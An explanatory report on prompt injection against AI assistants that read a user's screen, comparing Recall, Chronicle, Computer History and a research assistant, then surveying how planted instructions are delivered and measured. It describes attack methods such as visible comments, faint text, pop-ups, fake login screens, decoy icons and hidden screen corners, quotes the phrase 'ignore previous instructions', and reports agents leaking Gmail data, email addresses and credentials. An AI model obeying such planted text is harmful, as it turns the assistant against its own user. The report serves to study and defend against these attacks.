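# Prompt injection risks in AI assistants that read everything on a user's screen

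## What screen-reading assistants capture and how a prompt injection works

A screen-reading assistant is an AI assistant that takes in what a user's display shows, either as images or as text from the operating system. People use these assistants to explain error messages, fill in forms, or find documents they had open earlier. Some assistants look at the screen once, when the user asks, while others keep a record in the background all day. Much of what they read comes from other people, in emails, web pages, chat messages, shared documents, and advertisements. Prompt injection is an attack in which one of those people writes instructions for the assistant, and the assistant follows them.

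### Instructions and data in one input

Prompt injection is possible because a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, receives all its input as one sequence of tokens (word fragments turned into numbers) and produces a continuation. Before each reply, the software around the model assembles that sequence. It starts with standing instructions from the company that runs the product, then adds the conversation so far and whatever the task calls for, such as a web page, a file or search results. If there is a screenshot, an encoder turns it into tokens that join the same sequence.

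Developers put markers between these parts and train models to give the company's and the user's words more weight than the words of a web page. This helps, but the model learns this behavior through training, and nothing in its architecture prevents it from treating a sentence in the web page as a request.

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and mostly solved it. An attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a surname, and a poorly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the field's contents as a command. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after this attack in September 2022. Language models have no equivalent fix because they receive instructions and data in the same sequence.

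In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in content that an AI system reads, and the system follows it. As a harmless example, suppose a user opens a recipe for lentil soup and asks an assistant for a shopping list. The soup contains no turnips, but near the bottom of the page the recipe's author has written that any AI reading it should add a turnip to the list. If the assistant adds one, it has followed the author's instruction, even though the user never asked for a turnip and may not have scrolled far enough to see the instruction.

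In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. For example, a supermarket might restrict its chatbot to questions about deliveries, and a customer might type a message that gets it to discuss something else. OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex system card* defines prompt injection as an attacker manipulating a model's behaviour by injecting malicious instructions, which covers both direct and indirect injection. The distinction matters mainly because a direct injection harms the company running the system, while an indirect one harms the user, whose files, accounts and messages the assistant can reach.

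The wording of a sentence does not settle whether it is an injection. Someone who asks an assistant to install a program by following the steps on a web page wants it to obey a stranger's instructions. An email that reads "send me the March figures" is just information if the user asked for a summary of the inbox, and a task if the user asked the assistant to deal with the inbox. What makes the turnip sentence an injection is that the user gave the recipe's author no say over the shopping list. The model has to work that out from context, and it has only the token sequence to go on. (A page that lies about a price is a different problem again. It can do as much damage, but it misinforms the assistant and does not command it.)

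### Four ways of reading a screen

How much a stranger can put in front of the model depends a lot on when the assistant looks. The narrowest arrangement is a single capture on request. OpenAI's Appshots feature works like this: the user presses a pair of keys and ChatGPT receives the frontmost window. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), the attachment contains a screenshot together with text that the app makes available, and this text can extend beyond the visible area. So even a deliberate capture can hand over lines that the user has not read, such as the lower half of a long email. As for what happens to the picture, OpenAI treats a screenshot from within a chat in its Mac app as an ordinary file upload with the same retention rules, according to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*

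In a live screen share, the assistant receives a running view of the display from when the user starts the session until they end it, usually while the two are talking. Google added this to Gemini Live, its voice assistant, in 2025. The user has less control over what appears during the session than over when it starts and ends. For example, a message notification can appear for three seconds, and the model may receive it along with everything else on the screen.

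A computer-use agent reads the screen in order to operate the computer. The software takes a screenshot, the model picks an action such as clicking or typing, and the software carries it out and takes another screenshot to show the result. This loop repeats until the task is finished. In May 2026, OpenAI began letting its coding agent Codex "see, click, and type" in Windows applications, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026). Because the agent chooses where to look next, one page can lead it to another that the user has never seen. An injection can make an assistant that only answers questions give a wrong answer, but it can make an agent controlling a logged-in machine take actions such as sending an email.

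Continuous capture means recording screen content in the background without a separate request for each item. The user agrees once, in a settings menu. Nobody selects most of what is recorded, and the assistant may not use a given item until much later, in a conversation about something else. Three products show how this works in practice, and they differ in ways that affect injection risk.

### From capture to later use: Recall, Chronicle and Computer History

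Microsoft announced Recall for Windows in May 2024. Recall saves a snapshot of the screen every few seconds if something has changed, recognises the text in it, and builds an index so the user can search for a half-remembered chart or web page. Security researchers quickly showed that other programs could read the database in the preview version, and Microsoft postponed the launch and rebuilt the storage. The version it released in April 2025 runs only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a dedicated AI chip. It stays off until the user turns it on, processes the snapshots on the PC, encrypts them and the index, and requires a Windows Hello sign-in (face, fingerprint or PIN) to open them. Recall deletes old snapshots when they reach a time limit or the disk allowance fills up.

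Recall's exposure to prompt injection depends mainly on who or what reads its snapshots. In the April 2025 version, the reader is mainly the user, through a search box and a timeline. Models extract text from the snapshots and match it against searches, but no agent uses the snapshots as context for taking actions. A sentence that an attacker plants in a snapshot is therefore, for the most part, only searchable text. Theft of the stored snapshots is a separate risk.

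OpenAI's Chronicle appeared in April 2026, and The AI Economy's *OpenAI's Chronicle looks a lot like Microsoft's Recall* (2026) compared the two. Unlike Recall's record, Chronicle's was meant for Codex to read, so that people would not have to explain their work to it again in every session. In an example from Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex*, a user with an error message on screen would not have to paste it in, because Codex could infer it from Chronicle's memories.

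According to OpenAI's *Chronicle* documentation, the app captured the screen and saved the images in a temporary folder on the Mac. Periodically, it opened a short-lived Codex session, which could receive selected frames, text extracted from them by character recognition, timing information and local file paths. The session processed this material on OpenAI's servers and produced summaries, which OpenAI calls memories. The app saved these on the Mac as plain text files. OpenAI said that it did not store the screenshots on its servers after processing unless the law required it, and that it did not train on them. On the Mac, the app deleted captures older than six hours "while Chronicle is running", which leaves it unclear what happened to the last captures when a user quit the app.

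The memories lasted longer. They were unencrypted, stayed until the user deleted them, and could enter any later Codex session. They were also meant to change how Codex behaves. OpenAI's *Memories* page says that Codex remembers stable preferences, recurring workflows, project conventions and known pitfalls. A remembered convention, such as a team always running its tests before saving, works much like an instruction, however it got into the file, so planted memories are a concern in their own right. According to the Chronicle documentation, users could choose which model wrote the memories, and OpenAI's sample configuration names gpt-5.4-mini, a small model. The first model to read a hostile sentence was therefore not necessarily the one the user talked to.

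OpenAI warned that "Using Chronicle increases risk to prompt injection attacks from screen content." It gave the example of a user browsing a site that contains malicious instructions for agents, which Codex may then follow. OpenAI did not quantify the increase in risk.

Chronicle was an opt-in research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers on the Mac until 13 August 2026, when OpenAI replaced it with Computer History, a rebuilt system that takes no screenshots. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* that the new system records interaction events (clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts, switches between apps) and context from the Mac's accessibility system. The app keeps these events in its own storage area for up to 48 hours. A temporary Codex session on OpenAI's servers turns them into written summaries, which the app saves on the Mac, again as unencrypted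 plain text, until the user deletes them. OpenAI says it does not use the events for training, or retain them after processing unless the law requires it.

The feature is off by default. Pro users can switch it on, but in Business and Enterprise workspaces an administrator has to allow it first. At launch, OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A week later it opened the feature to Enterprise users there, and also to Business users. Press reports from launch week describe only the original exclusion.

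In MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History*, the reviewer got a new summary every ten minutes, one of which was just under 700 words long. At that rate, an eight-hour day would produce 48 files and more than 30,000 words. When the user later asks ChatGPT or Codex about something in them, the relevant files go to OpenAI as part of the prompt, and according to Tarre, some of the interaction events may go too. The reviewer also asked Codex to send a draft of the article to a colleague. Codex did what the reviewer wanted, using its computer-use ability to find the file and put it in the right conversation in Messages. The same assistant can therefore read the record of the user's screen and send files.

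| | Recall | Chronicle | Computer History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Released April 2025 for Copilot+ PCs | Preview from April 2026, replaced that August | Available since August 2026 on Macs |
| Default | Off | Off | Off |
| What it records | Pictures of the screen every few seconds, with the text in them | Pictures of the screen, with the text in them | Clicks, typing, shortcuts, app switches and text from accessibility features |
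| Where processing happens | On the PC | On OpenAI's servers | On OpenAI's servers |
| How long the raw record lasts | Until a time limit or disk allowance runs out | Six hours, while the feature is running | Up to 48 hours |
| How long summaries last | No written summaries | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them |
| Encryption | Yes, with a Windows Hello sign-in | None for the memory files | None for the memory files |
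| What reads it later | The user, through search | Later Codex sessions | Later ChatGPT and Codex conversations |

Of the three, Recall probably protects its stored record best against theft. Its encryption keeps other programs from reading the record but does little against injection, because an assistant with permission to read the record will also read the planted sentence. A Recall user's main protection against injection is described in the last row of the table.

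### Does Computer History read the screen?

Computer History arguably falls outside the definition of a screen-reading assistant. In *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*, Constantin (2026) calls it narrower than it sounds and says it replaces Chronicle's images with input events. If it recorded only input events, Computer History would be a log of the user's actions, and an outsider would have little opportunity to inject a prompt because the input would come from the user.

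OpenAI writes that the system uses interaction events "along with text and other context available through macOS accessibility features", in a passage quoted in Help Net Security's *ChatGPT's new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*. Those features give access to the accessibility tree, the operating system's structured description of the elements and text on screen, which exists so that screen readers can read it aloud to blind users. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* (2026) lists what the assistant receives: window titles, blocks of text, image captions in the browser, text as the user types it, and the names of the buttons and menus the user clicks. For videos, it gets the title and description but no footage, and for photographs, it gets file and folder names. It does not get the contents of masked password fields.

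The sample summary that MacStories published confirms this. For example, it records that an image-upload page showed one queued item and a control labelled "Upload 1". The page's developer put those words on the page, not the reviewer.

Computer History still reads the screen for the purposes of this report, because text written by other people can reach the model. Any website can set its own window title and write its own captions. The move away from pictures does block instructions that exist only in an image's pixels, since those don't enter the accessibility tree. But the tree may still include text that sighted users never see, such as the description a web designer attaches to an image. OpenAI seems to agree that the risk remains, since its warning about malicious websites is almost unchanged after the rebuild, except that it now names ChatGPT as well as Codex.

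Kaspersky, which sells security software, reports a test that a digital forensics researcher posted on X, in which two hours of normal computer use produced around 3,500 logged events. That is about one every two seconds, or nearly 300 per ten-minute summary if the interval that MacStories saw also applied there. This was a single test, and the total is not a count of chances to attack, because it does not separate events that carried text from outsiders from those that were just clicks. Users can delete entries and exclude particular apps and websites, but at this volume few seem likely to check the raw log as it builds up.

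### An observer that starts the work itself

Recall, Chronicle and Computer History mostly leave the record unused until somebody asks a question, although Computer History sometimes attaches a suggested automation to a timeline entry when it detects repeated work. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, November 2026) presents Coco, a research desktop assistant that goes much further by watching the screen and deciding for itself when to offer help.

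Coco's two main parts are an Observer Agent, which looks at a stream of screenshots, and an Execution Agent, which carries out tasks. In the paper's notation, the observer computes (y_t, h_t) = O(s_t, h_{t−1}), where s_t is the latest screenshots and their times, h_{t−1} is the context built up so far, and y_t is a yes-or-no decision about offering help. In a single pass, the observer writes a short note on what the user has been doing, a guess at what the user wants next, its decision, and a reason for that decision.

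All of this goes into a long-term memory. The system periodically summarizes the notes as general propositions about the user, each linked to the notes that support it. For the next step, it retrieves the most recent notes and the most relevant propositions as the new context h_t. When y_t is 1, Coco calls the Execution Agent with that context, and the agent can search the memory for more. The user then accepts or dismisses the offer, and Coco uses this reaction to adjust the observer.

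The hard part is deciding when to help, and Coco still often misjudges it. Shao and colleagues measure timing with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed chances to help and unwanted interruptions. They built a benchmark from recordings of computer tasks, in which a second model played four kinds of user, from one who wanted as much automation as possible to one who wanted help only when stuck. Three models scored between 0.12 and 0.19 without adaptation and between 0.35 and 0.48 with it. In a week-long trial with ten people, the score rose from 0.199 to 0.515, which is a large improvement.

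With a single capture or a computer-use agent, the user states a task, and a planted instruction has to divert the assistant from it. Coco instead uses the contents of the screen to help decide whether there is a task and what it is. Someone who can get text onto the display might therefore trigger an offer of help that the user never thought of requesting, and the Execution Agent begins preparing that help before the user has reacted. This is an inference from the design; the timing experiments did not measure it. Coco's memory adds to the concern, because the observer's note on a hostile web page comes back at later steps as the system's own account of what the user is doing.

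The researchers designed the observer to run on the user's own machine, on hardware such as a high-end Nvidia graphics card, so that raw screen content stays there. This makes it more private than Chronicle and Computer History, which both send their raw material to OpenAI's servers. Running the model locally does not prevent prompt injection, however, because the model still reads any instructions planted on the screen.

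## Why continuous capture gives attackers more openings

OpenAI warned that Chronicle raised the risk of prompt injection and repeated the warning for Computer History. It did not explain why recording a screen all day should be riskier than reading one page on request. The argument that it is riskier needs four premises:

1. The assistant takes in content that nobody asked it to read.
2. Outsiders can put content on the user's screen.
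3. Models do not reliably separate instructions from data.
4. Something with tools or private data later reads the record.

If any of these is false for a given product, most of the worry about that product goes away. All four seem plausible, but each has a decent objection.

### Content that nobody asked the assistant to read

Someone who opens a news site to read one article also displays the adverts, the comments and a column of links, and continuous capture can record all of it. But an agent that browses on request also reads hostile pages, and it is probably in more danger per page than a background recorder. When looking for a cheap flight, for example, it may open a dozen sites its user has never heard of, and it can act immediately on what it reads there.

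A browsing agent is exposed while its task runs, and the user knows that it is running. A continuous recorder also captures everything else the user does, and a model processes that activity before the user asks about it. For example, OpenAI suggests asking Computer History to "Find the planning document I was working on yesterday." By the time the user types that, a model has already read and summarised yesterday's activity, and the user has no reason to think about an advert that was on the screen at the time.

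Users can exclude particular apps and websites from Computer History or limit it to an approved list, according to Kaspersky. A very short list, such as one containing only a calculator, would expose the assistant to little or no text written by outsiders. But a list of apps can't separate a colleague's email from a stranger's, because both arrive in the same mail program.

### Who can write on someone else's screen

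Other people can put content on a user's screen without breaking into the computer. Whoever buys advertising space supplies the advert. Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, and a notification may display the first line before the user opens the message. People can also add text through chat messages and comments in shared documents, and in a video call another participant's shared window can fill the whole display. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an injection may even work without any direct input from the user.

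Attackers already use some of these routes. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another security company, Zscaler, found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *PhantomLint* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden prompts in documents, describes numerous CVs containing them, almost all telling the model to recommend the candidate. It also reports hidden prompts in academic preprints, theses, blog posts and personal homepages.

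Outsiders can put instructions on a user's screen, and some try. The better objection is that they try so rarely that an ordinary user will hardly ever encounter an attack.

### How rare planted instructions are

Prompt injections are very rare on the public web, according to the counts made so far. The largest count, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, mostly variations on "ignore previous instructions", and found 27,860 matches. Many of these were tutorials or articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted them, partly by hand and partly in groups of near-identical cases. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 1 page in 124,000. Searches of Censys and Shodan,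 two search engines for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections.

For an assistant that reads the screen, the relevant number is smaller still. About 70% of the injections were in places that a browser never displays, such as HTTP headers, the technical notes a server sends ahead of a page. When the researchers loaded the remaining pages in a browser in January 2026, they found only 236 injections that a person could see, or 1.5% of the total. These were on 222 pages. If all 222 came from Common Crawl, that is about 1 page in 5.4 million. A further 1,583 injections had disappeared by January, and counting every one of those as visible would raise the rate to roughly 1 in 800,000. (An assistant that uses the accessibility tree may pick up some of the hidden ones too.)

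Few of these injections would have done a desktop user much harm. The most common one is a request for the model to produce random numbers. Many others are meant to stop AI companies from collecting a site's text or to expose bots that fill in forms, and only 13 are meant to extract secrets. Khodayari and colleagues also found that injections were less common among the 10,000 most popular sites, where people presumably spend much of their time.

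*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is more alarming. It draws on the company's own monitoring data and describes 12 live cases, plus a scam advert whose page contained 24 attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve it. It classes 37.8% of the deliveries Unit 42 saw as visible plain text, about 25 times the 1.5% that Khodayari and colleagues found. HTTP headers explain part of the gap, since they make up half of Khodayari and colleagues' larger dataset and have no category of their own in Unit 42's breakdown. But removing them only raises the 1.5% to about 3%. The rest of the gap probably comes from how each group found its pages. Unit 42 does not publish a total, so readers cannot convert its percentages into a rate per page.

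In its April 2026 survey, *AI threats in the wild*, Google also searched Common Crawl for prompt injections. It matched known phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each passage, and then had people check the results. Most were pranks, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI agents away. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no starting number, so the absolute increase could be small.

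*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* is a smaller collection by Sewani of the security company Forcepoint, who searched its monitoring data for four trigger phrases. One of the ten cases is an instruction for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, found on a site that is also on Unit 42's list. Sewani takes shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates covering 95% of cases, but say that their data does not show coordination. People copying a well-known joke would also produce this kind of repeated wording.

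Common Crawl skips pages behind a login, so the two surveys based on it leave out inboxes, private chats, workplace documents and most social media. Their phrase searches would also miss instructions inside images and many of those in languages other than English. The surveys are therefore good evidence that planted instructions are rare on public web pages, but no comparable count exists for the rest of what appears on a screen.

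### Whether the model obeys

Irarrázaval (2026) describes the best evidence against the third premise in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*. He invited the public to email his assistant, Fiu, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and trick it into revealing a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secrets never leaked.

All 6,000 attempts failed. If they had been independent, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of attempts) would put the true success rate below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. But earlier emails affected how Fiu treated later ones. After about 500 emails, it wrote in its memory that it seemed to be in a coordinated security exercise. Obvious attacks also made it more suspicious of later emails in the same batch, until Irarrázaval changed the setup to process each email separately. Fiu also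 had instructions never to run commands from emails and to protect a named file, whereas an assistant that summarises somebody's whole working day has no single secret to guard.

Irarrázaval suspects that smaller models would do worse, which matters because Chronicle let users choose a small model to write its memories. In a summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues, small models followed up to 8% of injections in plain text. Willison quotes OpenAI's chief information security officer calling prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", and Gavish, who works on AI security at Google, says that it is not something a company solves and moves on from. The premise is only that models are unreliable, which remains true even if a good model now ignores nearly every crude attempt.

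### What reads the record later

An assistant with no tools and no memory generally gives an attacker little to exploit, and Sewani considers an assistant that can only summarise low-risk. Recall's April 2025 version is a reasonable example, since its main reader is the user. An attacker can still use such an assistant to deceive the user. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test in which hidden text in an email took over an unguarded summariser. If the user believes a false summary and pays the wrong invoice, the attack has succeeded even though the assistant has no tools.

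Computer History differs because its summaries enter conversations with an assistant that can operate the computer. No harm from this has been publicly reported so far. The OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Computer History Feature Raises Privacy and Security Concerns*, an AI-written entry in its AI incident monitor, classes the feature as a hazard for that reason.

Processing the screen locally, another commonly proposed defense, helps with privacy. As The AI Economy points out, sending frames to a company's servers creates another target and raises questions about subpoenas. But a local model, like Coco's observer, still reads whatever is planted on the screen. The attacker doesn't need to intercept anything, because a hijacked assistant that can send email can send the user's files from the user's own account. Local processing might even make the assistant more likely to obey planted instructions,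 since models that fit on an ordinary laptop tend to be small.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real product. Suppose that continuous capture takes in N third-party items a day for D days a year, that a share p of them carries an instruction, and that the model obeys a share q of those instructions. The expected number of hijacks per user per year is

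H = N × D × p × q.

An assistant that reads 400 items a day for 250 days reads 100,000 items a year. If 1 in 100,000 contains an injected instruction, the assistant encounters an average of one a year. If it follows 1% of them, the expected rate is 0.01 hijacks per user per year, or 100 a year in a company with 10,000 users. Under the same assumptions, an assistant that reads 10 items a day on request has an expected rate of 0.00025 hijacks per user per year, or two or three a year across the company.

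The table changes one assumption at a time in the continuous-capture case.

| Change | Hijacks per user per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| 40 items a day instead of 400 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 124,000 carries an instruction (all the crawled pages with injections in Khodayari and colleagues) | 0.008 |
| 1 in 5.4 million carries one (only the pages with visible injections) | 0.0002 |
| The model obeys 8% | 0.08 |
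| The model obeys 0.05% (the rough ceiling from Irarrázaval) | 0.0005 |

Because the factors multiply, a tenfold error in any of them produces a tenfold error in the result. The plausible range for volume is fairly narrow, but the rates for planted instructions in the table differ by a factor of more than 40, and the obedience rates by a factor of 160. The absolute figure of 0.01 could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

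The comparison between continuous capture and reading on request seems more reliable because the 40-fold difference comes from volume alone, but it assumes that p and q are the same in both cases. They may differ, because a browsing agent visits more obscure sites and often reads a page's hidden code. If the items it reads were 40 times as likely to carry an instruction, the two risks would be equal. The calculation supports the claim that continuous capture creates more openings, but it doesn't show that a recorder is more dangerous overall than a browsing agent.

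The calculation doesn't hold for a targeted attacker. The 1 in 100,000 figure describes instructions planted for any assistant that happens to read them. Someone who wants a particular person's files will write to that person, so the attacker chooses p. If the model obeys 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, 20 emails give a 1 − 0.99²⁰ chance of at least one success, or about 18%. A hundred emails give 63%. Sending them takes little work. One participant in Irarrázaval's experiment sent 20 variations in four minutes, though all of them failed. A real attacker would also drop the wordings that fail and improve the ones that nearly work. This is why Willison says that 99% is a failing grade in application security.

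Continuous capture helps this attacker more than the 40-fold ratio suggests. If an assistant reads only on request, the 20 emails have no effect until the user asks about them, but if a recorder is running, they may take effect just by appearing on the screen.

### What counting items leaves out

The calculation treats the 400 items as if they arrived one at a time, but a single screenshot can contain a company spreadsheet, a chat with a colleague and an advert from a stranger. Web browsers are designed to stop one site from reading another's content, whereas a screenshot combines everything into one image with no record of who wrote what. The accessibility tree is somewhat better because it shows which app and window each piece of text belongs to, but that isn't enough to establish whether an email's sender can be trusted. The model has to infer this, and an attacker can make that harder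 by imitating nearby text.

The same mixing puts secrets next to hostile text. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026), a design for filtering what screen-share assistants see, gives an illustrative example in which a shared terminal window displays a support ticket number, an API key (a password that programs use) and a sentence telling the assistant to ignore the user and reveal the key. The user wants help with the ticket, so the assistant has a good reason to look at the window. Because the key is already in the model's input, the attacker can skip the usual step of getting the assistant to find and open the file containing it, but still needs a way to get the key out.

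Negi and Beshane also list eight adversaries and mark which ones their design is meant to handle. Some, such as brief exposure, are failures that don't involve any particular attacker.

| Adversary | In scope? | Reason or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious screen content | Yes, the main one | Injection through displayed content is the central risk of screen sharing |
| Malicious meeting participant | Partly | Covers only what the participant displays |
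| User who tries to weaken the privacy policy | In the design only | Needs an authenticated lock that the researchers did not build |
| Assistant that repeats what it should withhold | Partly | Tests cover literal repetition and some indirect references |
| Sensitive content that appears briefly | Yes | Tests use simulated events, such as a window switch, with no live timing |
| Compromised servers or storage | No | Outside the prototype |
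| Poisoned model or supply chain | No | A broader security problem |
| Compromised operating system | No | Needs a trusted-computing design |

The dividing line is roughly between attackers who only need to get something displayed and those who have already broken into the machine, the servers or the model. This is a sensible distinction because malware that controls the operating system can read the screen without fooling any assistant. But it excludes the data-stealing malware that worries Kaspersky, which could copy Computer History's unencrypted summaries.

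However, PerceptFence is designed for live screen sharing, and the table has no separate row for an attacker who plants text for an assistant to read a month later. That attacker may be the most serious concern with continuous capture.

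## How an instruction can hide in what a screen shows

An attacker can write an instruction for a screen-reading assistant as an ordinary sentence in an email, as text too faint to read, or as a pattern of pixels that means nothing to a person. These forms, or carriers, differ in what the attacker has to control and how likely the user is to notice anything.

These attacks exploit two weaknesses. One is a perception gap, where the model receives something the user can't see. The other is an authority gap, where both see the same text but only the model treats it as an order. If the author of the soup recipe writes the turnip line in white letters on a white page, the assistant reads it but the user doesn't. If the line is in black below the ingredients, the user finds it odd and ignores it, but the assistant adds a turnip to the list.

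An attack with hidden text normally works only if the user doesn't notice the text and the model follows it. Removing hidden text is probably the most obvious defence, but it doesn't stop the model from following instructions in the text that remains.

### Text that anyone can read

The simplest way to put an instruction on a user's screen is to write it as visible text in a review, comment or message, which an attacker can do in any app that lets strangers post. *MobileProbe* (2026), a method for testing phone agents, sorts the ways of delivering an instruction partly by the permissions they require. Publishing text through an app requires none, while drawing a window over other apps requires a permission that Android does not grant by default.

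In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well attacks using visible text work. They took 96 screenshots from ten popular phone apps and used an image-editing model to insert text, in each app's own style, into regions where users can write. This produced 1,111 altered screenshots. They then gave a model an ordinary request, such as finding reviews that mention battery life, and checked whether its next action was the one the attacker wanted, such as adding the product to the cart. The five models tested, GPT-4o mini and four open-weight models, took the attacker's action in 23% to 30% of cases. The rate varied more by app than by model, averaging 43% on Amazon and 20% on TikTok. None of the models was among the strongest of 2026, and each test covered a single action.

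Guo and colleagues also rated how realistic each altered screenshot looked, and found almost no correlation with whether the attack succeeded (−0.03). A filter that rejects odd-looking content would therefore catch failed attacks about as often as successful ones. Their system also discarded wording that read as an outright command, so the inserted text was meant to pass for ordinary user content, but a stranger's comment still influenced what the models did next.

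Real products have had the same weakness. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* describes how Brave, which makes a competing browser, tested the AI browser Fellou. When the testers asked Fellou to open a page with instructions written on it in plain text, it went to the user's Gmail and sent the subject line of a recent email to an outside website. The security company Trail of Bits found four ways to get private Gmail data out of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, using text that imitated security checks, system instructions and requests from the user. These attacks target the authority gap directly, because the attacker pretends to be someone the assistant should obey.

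Some injections contain no command. In an example from Liu (2025), a user asks a phone agent to delete some recipes. A message on the screen misleads the agent into treating the app as broken, so it opens the phone's settings to try to clear the app's data. A person might well have done the same. In this case the authority gap overlaps with ordinary deception, and training a model to ignore commands on the screen would not obviously help.

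Continuous capture makes it easier for attackers to use visible text, because a comment only has to appear on the screen for the assistant to read it. A user or site moderator may notice the comment and report it, but few people read the comments under an article looking for instructions to an AI assistant.

### Pop-ups, fake login screens and decoy icons

Pop-ups are one of the older ways to hide an instruction on a screen. In late 2024, researchers diverted agents in desktop and web test environments by drawing template-based pop-ups over the page. Later work found pop-ups fairly weak at making an agent take one particular action. In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-ran the pop-ups against an agent called SeeAct with four open models. Guo and colleagues' paper has the same name but describes a different attack. SeeAct proposed the attacker's exact action in 15% to 29% of tasks,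 and went on to select the exact button in only 4% to 10%. These figures probably understate the disruption, because a pop-up that only distracted the agent counted as a failed attack.

A convincing copy of a familiar screen works much better. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, tested five open-source phone agents on phones that had a malicious app installed. The app waited for the agent to open WeChat, then covered it with a copy of the WeChat login screen. All five agents typed the user's credentials into the fake screen in all 20 trials. The attacker needs a lot of access, because the user must install the app and let it use Android's accessibility service. The copy was also fully visible, and a user watching the phone would probably have fallen for it too.

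Decoy icons can misdirect a model's clicks without containing any message. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, added harmless icons to 885 screenshots and asked 19 models to click a particular button. An automated search tried different icons and positions, such as a lookalike of the correct button on the opposite side of a toolbar, and kept whatever pushed the model's click furthest from its target. On the most robust models, this search worked 3.5 to 6.9 times as often as placing icons at random. After an attack succeeded once, the model clicked the planted icon in more than 15% of later trials, compared with under 1% for random icons.

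The decoy attack would be hard to carry out in practice because the search starts from the user's request and the position of the correct button, and the attacker also needs a way to draw on the screen. But it shows that an attacker can redirect an agent with content that contains no instruction and no hidden text.

Decoys and fake login screens depend on an agent that clicks and types, so continuous capture makes little difference to them. A tool that only records the screen would just log that a login screen appeared. But text inside a pop-up or notification enters the record like any other text.

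### Text too faint to notice

A screenshot stores every pixel as a set of numbers, so letters only slightly different in color from their background still have different pixel values. A person needs more contrast to read them, particularly on a dim or reflective display.

Brave used this difference against Comet, which lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. In the demonstration Willison describes, the user asked who wrote something on a page containing a photograph with nearly invisible instructions in it. Comet's assistant followed the instructions. It looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and opened an outside website with the address included in the link. According to Search Engine Journal, the browser appears to have extracted the faint text by character recognition and processed it as commands. Willison could not tell from Brave's post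 whether Perplexity or Fellou had fixed the problems.

Zhang and colleagues tested faint text more systematically. Their malicious app, which needed permission to draw over other apps, covered the screen with an almost transparent layer containing one harmless sentence. They showed screenshots to six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Every model read the sentence in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level of faintness. This establishes the perception gap but not whether models would obey faint text, because the sentence contained no instruction and the researchers scored only whether the model could read it. In a separate demonstration, a faint message got one agent to wait a few seconds before taking its next screenshot. The delay gave the malicious app time to alter that screenshot, and the attack ended with a harmless command running on the user's PC.

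Zhang and colleagues also hid a logo in a picture by changing only its colour, not its brightness, since human eyes are much less sensitive to small changes in colour. People saw a blank white image, but the model identified the logo. The researchers point out that an attacker could send such a picture through a chat app, without needing a malicious app on the phone.

On phones, an instruction can also hide in parts of a screenshot that the user can't see on the display. The screenshot is a full rectangle, but the display has rounded corners and often a hole for the front camera. Zhang and colleagues placed a short command in a corner, and all five agents recognised it. Software can mask the hidden areas, but the researchers see no straightforward fix for the mismatch between the display and the screenshot.

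*When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people miss faint text while agents act on it. The attacker in the study publishes a phone app and fixes the planted content before release, without knowing what users will ask for. For agents that look at screenshots, the researchers put a decoy button behind the front camera and faint text near the top of the screen. For agents that read the accessibility tree, they put the text and the button in the tree. They counted an attack as successful if the agent tapped the decoy within five steps in at least two of three runs.

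Across 546 tasks in 13 apps, the agents were misled 67% of the time on average, counting both kinds of carrier. AppAgent, the only agent that relied solely on screenshots, tapped the decoy in 56% to 84% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. The unweighted average of those results is also 67%.

Li and colleagues then showed screenshots to 186 people and had nine others use the app on their own phones. None of the 195 noticed the faint text without prompting. Even after the researchers told the screenshot group where to look, 37% could not see it, and another 21.5% could see it only after zooming in or turning up the brightness. This is good evidence that users won't spot the attack, but weaker evidence about ordinary web pages, because an app's developer has far more control over the screen than someone who comments on a web page.

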